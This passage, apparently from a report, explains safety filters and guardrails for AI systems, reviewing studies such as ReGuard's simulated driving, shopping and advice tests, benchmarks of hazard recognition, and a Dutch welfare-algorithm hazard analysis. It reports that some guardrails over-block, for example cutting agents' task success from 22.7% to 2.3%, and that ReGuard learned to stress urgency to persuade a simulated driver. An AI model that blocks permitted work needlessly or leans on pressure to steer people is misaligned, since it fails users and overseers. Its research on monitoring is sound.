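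In their other task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A colour camera can show a spill only once it happens. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake for only one such movement.

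Kim and colleagues distinguish between known and unknown unknowns. The bowl's material is a known unknown if the chatbot's internal state allows for metal bowls, and the chatbot can then ask about it. Otherwise the material is an unknown unknown, so the chatbot has no reason to ask, and the monitor will approve the sentence with confidence. The paracetamol in the flu medicine could be either kind, depending on whether the model connects flu medicines with paracetamol.

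The researchers could partly fix both problems. For the wax, they used thermal images during training and only the colour camera afterwards. For the rice, they adjusted how cautious the filter was based on how well the model predicted spills. Safety improved in both cases, but the robot also became more cautious. These were two tasks with one robot arm, so the numbers are weak evidence about chatbots, although the cause of the problems would be the same.

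Bajcsy and Fisac propose giving the AI better information about people's needs. They describe four ways to do this, from rules that designers build in to inferences from a person's behaviour.

### An average in the equation

To calculate V, Bajcsy and Fisac break the game into rounds. The value now depends on the current margin and on the value after one more round:

V(z) = max over a, min over b, of min{ℓ(z), E[V(next z)]}

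E stands for the expected value, here an average over what the AI may observe next. The equation therefore uses the worst case for the human's action but an average over observations. The definition of the safe set requires the AI to stay out of F at all times, with no averaging.

The difference can change the verdict. Imagine that the child obediently picks a bowl with a microwave-safe label, but one label in ten is wrong. The chatbot then receives a photo. With a probability of 0.9 it shows popcorn, and the value is 1. With a probability of 0.1 it shows a fire, and the value is −1. The average is

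0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

With a starting margin of 2, the equation gives min(2, 0.8) = 0.8, so the state counts as safe even though one attempt in ten ends in a fire. With these margins, it would still count as safe if half the labels were wrong.

The result also depends on the scale of the margin, which is arbitrary in this example. If the developer rates a fire at −10 instead of −1, the average becomes −0.1 and the state counts as unsafe. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a fire, which the distinction between values and needs was supposed to make unnecessary. The equation also undermines the theorem, because a monitor that relies on it may approve an action after which the fallback policy can fail.

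In principle, an engineer can fix this simply by replacing the average with the minimum over all possible observations, which gives −1 here. Hsu and colleagues' equation for robots already has this form. They include errors in prediction and perception in a single disturbance and assume its worst value. This makes the system more cautious, since any mislabelled bowl would block the sentence.

In 2025, Pandya and colleagues kept the average but dropped the imaginary opponent, so their equation also averages over what happens next in the world. They mention a stricter alternative in a footnote, which is to consider every real situation that the AI's internal state could represent, and say this corresponds to a worst-case value function. Their version is easier to train but further from guaranteeing that a critical need will never go unmet.

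### How much human behaviour to plan for

Bajcsy and Fisac write that an AI should be able to maintain safety for "any conceivable human behavior". Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything an AI could do. A child can put a fork in the microwave whatever the chatbot says, even if it says "please don't use the microwave". If B(z) contains that action, every sentence the chatbot could say has a worst case of −1, as does saying nothing. The safe set is then empty, so there is no case to which the theorem applies.

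Roboticists have run into this problem before. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people have often made machines too cautious even in ordinary encounters. Hsu and colleagues mention robots that froze in crowds and early automated cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic.

The formal model is less strict than the sentence about any conceivable behaviour suggests, because designers can narrow B(z), the set of possible human actions. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless acts, such as a harmful action by someone who, as far as the AI can tell, knows the consequences. They also propose using language models to simulate how people might respond, so that the limits fit the situation. A professional cook and a child would then have different sets of possible actions.

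More generally, Hsu and colleagues say that critics who complain that such methods demand absolute safety are misinterpreting them. A guarantee specifies the conditions under which a certain kind of failure won't happen, and those conditions can include assumptions about how people nearby will behave.

This is a fair answer to the charge of impossibility, but it makes the judgment about safety depend mostly on how someone chooses B(z). In the example above, one assumption about whether children do as they are told changed the value from 1 to −1. A company under pressure to release a helpful chatbot has a reason to assume that they do. The rule about reckless acts is also doubtful for children. A ten-year-old who has just read that metal sparks in a microwave "knows the consequences" in some sense, and may try it for that reason.

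The category of reasonably foreseeable misuse in ISO/IEC Guide 51 offers a better test of what belongs in B(z). Ignoring an instruction about bowls would fall within B(z), but deliberately microwaving a fork after a clear warning might not. Engineers would still disagree about particular cases, but they could settle some of them with accident records and observations of real users.

### Hard constraints, probabilities and tolerable risk

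Even with a sensible B(z), no one can compute V exactly for a chatbot. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method works for systems with at most six continuous variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with their number. A language model's internal state has thousands of them. Developers therefore have to approximate the value function and the fallback policy with machine learning, for instance by training an AI against a simulated opponent, and these approximations will sometimes be wrong.

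Bajcsy and Fisac accept this. They expect statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, rather than proof that a failure is impossible as long as the assumptions hold. They also warn that a system with very good statistics can still suffer an extremely rare event with dramatic consequences. In practice, then, their hard constraint becomes a limit on the probability of failure:

probability of never entering the failure set ≥ 1 − δ

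Here δ (delta) is the largest permitted probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues point out that setting δ to zero gives the hard constraint, provided that the probabilities cover everything the hard constraint treats as possible.

It matters whether δ applies to a whole conversation or to each message. With a limit of 0.001 per message and independent risks, the probability of at least one failure in 50 messages can reach

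1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or almost 5%. A limit for each message is easier to check, but the definition speaks of "at all times", so the limit for the whole interaction is the relevant one.

A limit on probability still differs from tolerable risk. In a hypothetical case, one in 10,000 children uses a metal bowl despite being told "use a microwave-safe bowl", and F includes any metal bowl in a running microwave.

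| Approach | Condition | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No behaviour in B(z) leads to failure | Blocked if B(z) includes children who ignore the instruction; otherwise permitted |
| Limit on probability | Failure is no more likely than δ | Permitted if δ is 1 in 1,000; blocked if δ is 1 in 100,000 |
| Tolerable risk | Society accepts the combination of probability and severity | Depends on how many of these children get hurt, how badly, and what the alternatives are |

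For the last row, an engineer needs more information. If a million children a year ask the chatbot about popcorn, 100 of them will use metal. If one in 50 of those gets a burn, the chatbot is involved in two burns a year. The engineer might compare this with burns among children who follow the instructions on the packet, or who get no answer and use the hob. Neither of the other approaches requires these comparisons. The filter also treats a scorched oven door and a house fire alike if both are in F.

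The three are more alike in practice than they look. A developer who leaves disobedient children out of B(z) has accepted the risk that they exist, without estimating it. Tolerable risk at least requires someone to write down an estimate that others can criticise.

The hard constraint makes failures easier to investigate. If a system fails despite a sound guarantee, someone's explicit assumption was wrong, and investigators can look for it. Under a probability limit, the developer can always attribute a failure to the 1-in-100,000 chance that the limit allowed.

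It also protects unusual people. Bajcsy and Fisac note that the filter doesn't need a probability for each kind of behaviour, so a rare but plausible response counts as much as a common one. A child who reads poorly may be one user in several thousand and hardly affect an average, but if B(z) includes misreading the instruction, the filter has to find a sentence that works for that child too. They add that predictions that don't rank responses by likelihood are harder to misuse for manipulating people.

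Hsu and colleagues recommend choosing between a probability limit and a robust guarantee according to the stakes. A probability limit suits a robot vacuum cleaner, which may occasionally bump into things. They prefer robust guarantees for automated driving, where extreme events are serious but rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss. The stakes of using a general-purpose chatbot vary by conversation, so it doesn't fit either category. Most conversations carry less risk than a robot vacuum cleaner, but some concern medicines or fire, and the same request for a snack can be low-stakes or high-stakes depending on who sends it.

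Whichever limit a developer chooses, a filter that misses fewer dangerous actions will usually block more safe ones too. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters for a robot that detects obstacles with a camera. The researchers adjusted each filter to let through about the same fraction of dangerous actions. One filter, which used an internal representation trained only to tell safe from dangerous, blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two.

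The other filters used representations that also had to support the robot's planning. These representations grouped almost every safe action with a dangerous one, and a filter can't accept one action in a group and refuse another. Similarly, a chatbot whose internal state doesn't distinguish metal bowls from ceramic ones would have to help with both or refuse both.

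## Guardrails tested in simulated driving and online shopping

Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal included a theorem and a sample conversation about popcorn, but no working filter. They and four colleagues have since built one, called ReGuard, and tested it on language models that steered a simulated car, managed a shopping cart and advised a simulated driver. The team published the results (Pandya et al.) in July 2026, after releasing a preprint in October 2025.

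### Blocking and recovery

Most guardrails for language models can only flag and block dangerous outputs, which doesn't help when a car is already heading for an obstacle. ReGuard is a safety filter, so it replaces an action it predicts will lead to a failure with one that can still prevent that failure.

A guardrail can also predict risk without helping the agent recover. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that estimates the risk an AI agent has built up over many steps but can only pass, hold or block the next action, so somebody still has to decide what the agent should do instead.

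Too much caution can stop an agent from completing its tasks. *SafePred* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on tasks where the danger appears late. A generic defence raised compliance with the safety rules from 93.2% to 100%, but cut the agent's success rate from 22.7% to 2.3%.

### Learning from crashes

In the driving test, a language model steers a car past two round obstacles at a constant 10 metres per second. Every half second, the model gets a text with the car's position and heading and the distance and direction of each obstacle, then chooses left, right or straight on. The drive fails if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the road.

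ReGuard is a small language model, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. Such a model gives every possible next word a score, which normally reflects how well the word continues the text. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that its scores estimate how close the car will come to failure if it takes a given action and then drives as safely as it can. A negative score means a failure is coming. The monitor and the recovery policy both use these scores. The monitor checks whether the proposed action's score is negative, and the recovery policy picks the action with the highest score.

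The training method is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. After each move, the simulator measures the margin ℓ, the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Training then pulls the move's score towards

(1 − γ) × ℓ + γ × min(ℓ, best score available next)

where γ (gamma) is 0.99. Suppose the car is still 6 metres clear after a move, but the best move available next has a score of −2. The target is

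0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.92

so the first move gets a negative score too, although nothing has happened yet. Over 400,000 rounds of training, the effect of a crash spreads back to the earlier moves that made it unavoidable. Nobody has to label any text as dangerous. For driving, the researchers added a term for reaching the end of the course, so a car that avoids obstacles but gets nowhere doesn't count as a success.

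They let ReGuard steer the car by itself and compared it with eight alternatives.

| What steers the car | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that gets the car's exact position and heading as numbers | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama trained to copy that network's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama trained on another language model's opinion of each move | 44.4% | 55.6% |
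| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the network with exact information, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. The comparison with the large models is less fair, because those models had no training for this course and GPT-5 had little time to reason. Newer models may also do better.

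ReGuard's monitor caught only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy couldn't rescue the car, though it correctly passed 99% of those from which the policy could. The theorem behind safety filters doesn't apply here because it assumes that the monitor correctly predicts whether the policy can recover. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and say that the monitor overestimates what the recovery policy can do.

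### Why stopping comes too late

In a further test, other language models drove, and ReGuard stepped in only when its monitor predicted a failure. The researchers trained ReGuard once and then used it to shield three models of increasing size. All three had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with any other guardrail.

The researchers compared it mainly with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a safety classifier for language models. They trained this monitor on 200,000 moves, each labelled by whether the car's very next position was a failure. When the monitor detected danger, it ended the simulation. This produced the lowest failure rate, since stopping a drive early prevents a crash, but no more drives reached the goal than without a guardrail.

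Adding a recovery policy to this monitor hardly helped, even when it was the one that completes 81.9% of drives if it steers all the time. The monitor called on it too late. The measurements in the paper's prompts show how this happens. On their scale, an obstacle has a radius of 10 metres, and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. A car that is heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start turning when it is still

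√((12 + 10)² − 12²) ≈ 18.4 metres

from the centre, which is 8.4 metres from the edge. It covers 5 metres between decisions. A monitor that looks one move ahead therefore raises the alarm within 5 metres of the edge, when steering can no longer help.

The alarm would be too late even for a real car, which could brake, unlike the simulated one. Stopping from 10 metres per second takes about 7 metres when braking at 7 m/s².

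### A shopping cart with a limit of $50

In the shopping test, an agent has to get a cart of up to ten items below a $50 budget. It reads the text of the web page and can remove at most five items before checkout. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total. An agent that removes cheap items first may reach checkout with the expensive ones still in the cart, as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did.

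The researchers tried eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o succeeded with seven, two of the untrained Llama models with five each, and a third with four. A difference of two carts out of eight could easily be luck. GPT-4o's result suggests that a general model can handle some constraints without special training, perhaps because shopping pages are common on the web.

This test is weak evidence about serious financial harm. Pandya and colleagues mention bankruptcy in their abstract, but the failure they measured was a cart that cost more than $50. They also didn't measure whether users got what they wanted. A few lines of ordinary code that always delete the most expensive item would do as well as any AI, because no other choice of five items lowers the total further.

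### A simulated driver who takes advice

The third setting is the closest to a conversation. The AI can only advise a driver, in a sentence of fewer than 20 words. The driver is another language model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, which reads the advice and picks a direction.

The researchers used two versions of this driver. One had no instructions about advice. The other would listen only if the advice sounded very urgent, and would otherwise deliberately choose a different direction. The adviser's prompt described this condition and included the correct direction, which the network had computed from exact information. The adviser's task was therefore to persuade the driver rather than to work out what was safe.

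| Advice | Failed, ordinary driver | Failed, driver who needs urgency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 67.8% |
| From ReGuard, only when the monitor predicted danger | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| From an untrained Llama, at every step | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| From ReGuard, at every step | 15.1% | 46.5% |

For the ordinary driver, most of the benefit came from including the correct answer in the adviser's prompt, since the untrained adviser did almost as well as ReGuard. Training mattered more for the driver who needs urgency. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended direction in capital letters, which cut failures by about ten percentage points. Nearly half of these drives still failed, although the adviser's prompt always contained the right direction.

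Failures also rose when ReGuard intervened only on the monitor's signal, which suggests that the monitor sometimes gave no signal when the driver needed help. Even so, ReGuard intervened at 72.4% of steps with the driver who needs urgency. A person told that nearly everything was very urgent might soon stop believing it, but repeated warnings don't make the simulated driver less responsive.

The simulated driver also needs no time to listen. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 20-word sentence takes 8 seconds, during which the car would travel 80 metres of the 90-metre course. Even "steer left now" takes over a second to say. The car would travel about 12 metres in that time, more than the 8.4 metres it needs to turn away from an obstacle. The test shows that a guardrail can learn to influence a driver through words, but not that people could act on those words in time.

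### Real people in a racing simulator

The evidence about people comes from studies of filters that correct a person's actions directly. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), which Fisac also worked on, 83 people raced around a simulated Silverstone circuit using a real steering wheel and pedals. The average participant had driven a car but never raced. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure.

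Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes under their group's condition, and then for another five without help. In the middle session, 29 people had a last-resort filter, 29 had a smooth filter, and 25 had none. The researchers told everyone they might get AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect every group.

Both filters used the same value function. The last-resort filter left the driver alone until the value reached zero, just before failure became unavoidable, and then took over completely. The smooth filter limited how fast the value could fall. At each control step, the value had to stay at or above 70% of its previous level, so it could drop from 10 to 7, then to 4.9. If the driver's action broke this rule, the filter looked for the closest action that satisfied it. Arrows on the screen showed each correction.

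Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than those without help. They did slightly better than the last-resort group, but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences in collisions with the other car.

People felt more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-resort filter, even though the smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during only 19.7%. The smooth filter's corrections were smaller on average. In the last-resort group, the sense of control fell compared with the first session. These drivers seem to have minded a sudden takeover more than frequent small corrections, although in theory a filter that waits until the last moment gives people the most freedom.

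Drivers without a filter felt most in control, but the difference between them and drivers with the smooth filter wasn't statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude from this that the smooth filter doesn't compromise people's sense of control. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance with groups of 25 and 29 people. Satisfaction, however, was significantly higher with the smooth filter than in either of the other groups.

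The last session removed the filters to test whether people had come to rely on them. Both filter groups got slower, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences weren't significant either, but ten minutes is very little time to become dependent on a filter.

### When two safe commands collide

A smaller study is about robot arms that follow a mix of a person's commands and an AI's. If a pillar stands between the robot's hand and a cup, the person might steer left around it while the AI steers right, and the average of the two commands would send the hand straight into the pillar. Each command is safe on its own, so a filter has to check the combination.

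In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) built such a filter and tested it with ten people controlling a robot arm in virtual reality. With the filter, participants reported more trust, a stronger feeling of safety and less interference, and they preferred it overall. With ten people this is only a hint, but it agrees with the racing study.

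It is less certain whether people would accept a filter when the stakes are high. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) presents a survey of 21 people, all under 35, about household robots. The riskier a task seemed to them, the more they wanted to preserve their sense of agency. People may therefore resist a safety filter, which takes over when there is danger. However, none of the people surveyed had used such a filter, and the drivers in the racing simulation knew that a crash couldn't hurt them.

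### Without a simulator

ReGuard could learn from crashes because crashing a simulated car harms no one. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other uses of AI lack a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are safe. A developer without one has to ask people, or another language model, whether an action was safe.

The driving test suggests how much this can raise the failure rate. Two of the alternatives to ReGuard used the same small Llama model and training algorithm, but one learned from a network with exact information about the car and the other from a language model's opinions. The first failed in 16.2% of drives and the second in 55.6%. A language model that judged better would presumably narrow the gap, but the developer would need real outcomes to find out how good its judgments are.

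*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails in which a language model with no training on outcomes predicts the consequences of an action. If it predicts a bad outcome, the guardrail sends the action back and the agent has to think of another. In office-type computer tasks, the guardrails raised the safety scores of all four agents tested by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. But three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used more than six times as much text. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for three.

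The predictions were also less reliable further ahead, where a predictive guardrail should have its advantage. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, perhaps because an agent sometimes benefits just from having to reconsider. ReGuard learns from outcomes and has its own recovery policy, so these results don't refute it, but they do suggest that asking a language model to look ahead is a poor substitute for that training.

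Conversations about people's critical needs resemble this situation much more than the driving test. A simulator can measure the distance to an obstacle in metres and the room left in a budget in dollars. Liver damage from too much paracetamol is also measurable, but it appears days later and outside the chat. Many other needs have no agreed unit of measurement. A developer could simulate the users with a language model, as Pandya and colleagues did with their driver. But if the simulated users follow advice more readily than real ones do, the guardrail will learn to give advice that works only on them, and the developer won't see a crash that reveals the mistake.

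## How critical needs are identified, with public-sector algorithms as the example

ReGuard, the guardrail for simulated driving and shopping, could learn from failures because its developers had decided in advance what counted as one. In most uses of AI, nobody has made that decision beforehand. A city that uses software to check welfare claims has to work out whether wrongly refusing a payment is a nuisance or something the system must never do, and find out what else claimants can't do without.

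### Needs and wants

In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins argues that a person needs something if they can't avoid harm without it, regardless of what they want. This excludes needs that depend on a goal. For example, someone needs a concert ticket only if they want to go, and staying at home won't harm them.

By this test, people can need things they have never thought about. The person with flu needed to take less than 4,000 milligrams of paracetamol a day, although they didn't know the flu medicine contained any. This is a problem for developers who train chatbots on human feedback, because people's choices between two answers show which one they prefer, and that may be the one that harms them.

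Wiggins's test depends on how "harm" is defined. If every disappointment counts as harm, all wants become needs again. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough define serious harm more narrowly, as whatever stops people from taking part in the life of their society and pursuing their own goals. Everyone therefore has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, whatever their goals. Autonomy is the ability to make informed choices and act on them, which requires understanding, mental health and real opportunities.

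Food, housing and a secure income matter because they serve these two needs, and societies provide them in different ways. A welfare payment is a means of meeting the needs rather than a need itself, but a claimant with no other income will soon be unable to buy food or pay the rent without it.

### The marks of a critical need

Only some needs are critical. A tired person needs sleep, but a chatbot that keeps them up until midnight hasn't caused a safety failure. Wiggins grades needs partly by how bad the harm would be and by whether something else could replace what is missing. Bajcsy and Fisac write of damage that is "often irreparable". Together, these sources suggest three practical marks of a critical need: the harm is severe, it is hard to undo, and the person has no substitute.

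| Candidate | Severity | Can anyone undo the harm? | Is there a substitute? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding peanuts with a severe allergy | A reaction can kill | Not if the person dies | Medicine can treat a reaction but doesn't reliably replace avoiding the food | Yes |
| Keeping one's savings | From mild to ruinous, depending on the amount | Sometimes, over years of work | Other income, family or welfare, for those who have them | Below a certain amount |
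| Not being offended | Usually mild | It usually passes | The person can end the conversation | No |

A constraint often needs a threshold. For someone with a good salary, losing a tenth of their savings is a setback, but someone who can't pay next month's rent may lose their home. The shopping assistant therefore has to keep a user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, and it follows the user's preferences for any money beyond that.

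A rude remark that only offends someone does not violate a critical need, but abuse that damages their mental health does. Bajcsy and Fisac count psychological harm and social ostracism, along with injury and financial ruin, among the states that violate a critical need.

Some of the marks can also be present without the others. A broken arm is severe but usually heals, and most people would still want an AI to treat it as a failure. It therefore makes more sense to weigh the three marks together than to require all of them.

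### Four ways to learn about needs

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways for an AI to find out what people need. These ways differ in whether the need is everyone's or one person's, and in whether anybody states it.

| Source | Whose need | How the AI learns of it | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Designers write it down in advance | No advice that takes an adult over 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day | The rule doesn't fit the person, whose damaged liver may tolerate less |
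| Common sense | Everyone's | From the model's general knowledge | People must not get an electric shock | The model overlooks a danger |
| Direct feedback | One person's | The person says so | A user mentions a severe allergy | The person doesn't know about it or sees no reason to mention it |
| Need reading | One person's | The AI infers it from behaviour | A user breaks off whenever a certain topic comes up, perhaps because of a past trauma | The user was only bored |

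Factory rules are easy to inspect, but someone has to foresee the situations in which they apply. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a robot to take a chainsaw to a table leg. The instruction may be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

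Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write rules for robots from examples. A model looked at an ordinary photo of a home or office and suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator added it to the photo. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. When the AI used the best set of generated rules, it agreed with people's judgements in 84.3% of cases, more often than when it used rules written by people. The team still doesn't recommend one set for everybody, because rules have to suit local law and culture.

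People in this test judged whether an instruction was undesirable. The researchers chose "undesirable" because it covers preferences as well as injuries, so the 84.3% figure does not separate needs from wants.

Direct feedback has a similar problem. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) proposes a method for checking an AI system's ethics, starting from what its users say they require. The developer then uses STPA, the hazard analysis applied above to the Tempe car, to find how the system could violate those requirements. This directs the work towards concerns that somebody actually has. But people also state requirements that aren't needs, and the users may not be the people at risk. The paper's example is software that shortlists job applicants. Recruiters use the software, but if it makes a mistake, an applicant loses the chance of a job.

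Feedback can also come too late. A person with a nut allergy can't teach a chatbot about it by having a reaction first.

The four sources work better together because they tend to fail in different cases. A chatbot with some common sense can allow for an allergy even if the user hasn't mentioned one. A factory rule can make it ask about allergies before it suggests a recipe, and the user's answer is direct feedback. This still fails if the user doesn't know about the allergy, but the user no longer has to bring it up.

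### Tests of common sense

In 2024, the evidence that language models have the necessary common sense was anecdotal. Besides the popcorn conversation, Bajcsy and Fisac asked GPT-4 about bowls in microwaves. It flagged a metal bowl as a hazard but not a microwave-safe one. Researchers have since tested this more systematically.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark takes its scenarios from a US database of injuries treated in about 100 hospital emergency departments. The database grows by roughly 500,000 injuries a year. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four choices, rate its severity, and assess what difference an action would make, such as telling the grandmother immediately. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports how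 the leading models of September 2025 did.

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Say whether the injury would be highly severe | Same scenarios | 88.7% correct on average for the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | Same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
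| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | Same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Recognise risks in video | 287 generated videos | Lower than for text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that a robot with given limits can handle | 164 generated images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

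Given text about the pill, a model will usually identify poisoning as a risk, but it is worse at judging whether a particular response will help. A safety filter needs to make that judgment because it has to choose between actions.

The written questions also reveal that there is a danger, which a real kitchen doesn't. Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *HomeSafeBench*, left more for the model to discover. It moves through a simulated home, sees what a camera on its body would show, and has to report any hazards. The best model scored 34.7%, compared with 98.0% for a human inspector. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of reported hazards that are real, with recall, the share of real hazards that the model reports:

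F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision was much higher than recall for all models, so they missed hazards more often than they reported false ones. If the best model's precision had been 80%, for example, its recall would have been about 22%, and it would have missed nearly four in five hazards.

Two tests extend this work. *TSHA* (2026) uses pictures and videos that each contain several hazards, such as a child alone near a dangerous object or clutter in front of an emergency exit. The 22 models tested were far from good enough at finding them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which is separate from Yao and colleagues' similarly named test, uses videos of household robots about to do something unsafe. It also draws on the hospital records, because these contain rare accidents that invented examples often leave out.

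A robot has to recognise a danger early enough to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues showed models videos of injuries and asked for the last moment at which a robot could still have intervened. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. By comparison, a cup that slides off a 75-centimetre-high table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In a different test, models have to find the video frame that shows an important moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google's newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average in that test (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

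The scores in the table may favor Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's own models wrote the scenarios and produced the videos. The researchers also had five people answer each question and removed scenarios on which those people disagreed too much. This makes the scoring fair, but it leaves out the cases in which it is hardest to say what someone needs. Emergency departments record injuries to the body, so a model could get every question right and still not notice that a user is about to lose their savings.

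Training can reduce some of the weaknesses. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 additional examples, it broke fewer physical limits than any of the general models. Graesser and Xu (2026) have since reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics models perceive injury risks better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. Google used its own benchmark and compared only Gemini models, so these results don't show how far the models still fall short of a human inspector.

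Google is cautious about relying on these abilities. Its documentation for Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026) prohibits using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Cooking next to a child would seem to count as such work. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar systems, concludes that current systems are "far from understanding safety in any autonomous sense".

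### A welfare algorithm in a Dutch city

Common sense is even less help in finding the dangers in welfare claims, because they lie in office routines that outsiders don't know. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried to find these dangers by asking people who work inside the system and people who deal with its effects.

The researchers studied one program, Avola, which helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies welfare law as a set of coded rules, which legal experts have checked, and doesn't use machine learning. A caseworker makes the final decision. The city lists Avola as high-risk in its public algorithm register, which contains 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones, including one that monitored improper waste disposal.

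Welfare has the features of a critical need for someone with no other income. A wrongful refusal can leave them without money for food or rent, and people who qualify for welfare rarely have savings. A later payment can replace the money, but it doesn't give them back a flat they have already lost.

Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations concerned with rights and open government. The researchers first interviewed the city's staff. They then used the interviews, the register and internal documents to draw a preliminary map of Avola and the people and offices around it. After that, they held a workshop with the other four participants to discuss the register.

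Six of the eight took part in the mapping itself. City staff met separately from the others, and each workshop lasted three hours. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, participants got the map on a large sheet of paper and a worksheet with 11 questions. The questions included:

- Where would you place yourself on the map?
- What is missing?
- Which part would you like to know more about?
- What assumptions did you have to make?
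- What do you know about complaints procedures that the map doesn't show?

They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes and kept drawing for another 40. The researchers combined the six maps into one.

City staff added the politicians who commissioned Avola and decide whether to approve it. The civil society staff added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether those still applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff added youth support organisations and counsellors who could help claimants, and wondered whether claimants know what data about them the city uses.

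### From the maps to losses

The researchers used the combined map for an STPA. The table lists the three losses from the published part of the analysis and one way each could happen.

| Loss | How it could happen | What pointed to it |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant is refused welfare they are entitled to | Avola works with outdated personal data, and the caseworker accepts its recommendation | The ombudsman's staff raised the problem of outdated data |
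| Avola's performance gets worse | Staff handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices a pattern and asks the developer for a correction | Civil society staff asked what the error reports contain |
| A claimant can't contest a decision | The ombudsman can't find out how the developer tested the coded rules | Outside participants found the register's information on the risk assessments insufficient |

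The first row shows why the caseworker's final say may offer little protection. The register presents it as a safeguard, but a civil society participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and one who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification for colleagues to check. A caseworker might also trust Avola because it simply applies the law, even though correct rules give a wrong answer when the data are out of date.

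The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. They found no evidence of violations, but the document's answer to a question about errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Even a small error rate can matter. If 5,000 eligible people applied in a year and the city wrongly refused 0.2% of them, ten would not get money they were entitled to. De Troya and colleagues think the city lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly, but note that the developer may have tested Avola more carefully than the document shows.

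The study shows that outsiders can find hazards that aren't visible in a public register. It can't show that Avola's designers had missed them, because no developers took part. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the study didn't measure how often any of them happens.

A larger limitation is that no claimants took part. The participants mapped the system, and the researchers turned the maps into the full analysis. The workshops therefore mainly revealed how the city could fail to meet a need that everyone already recognised, and were less suited to discovering other needs. One member of the ombudsman's staff said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. Talking with claimants about their first month without money might have revealed other needs, such as keeping the phone that the city tries to reach them on.

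### When needs conflict

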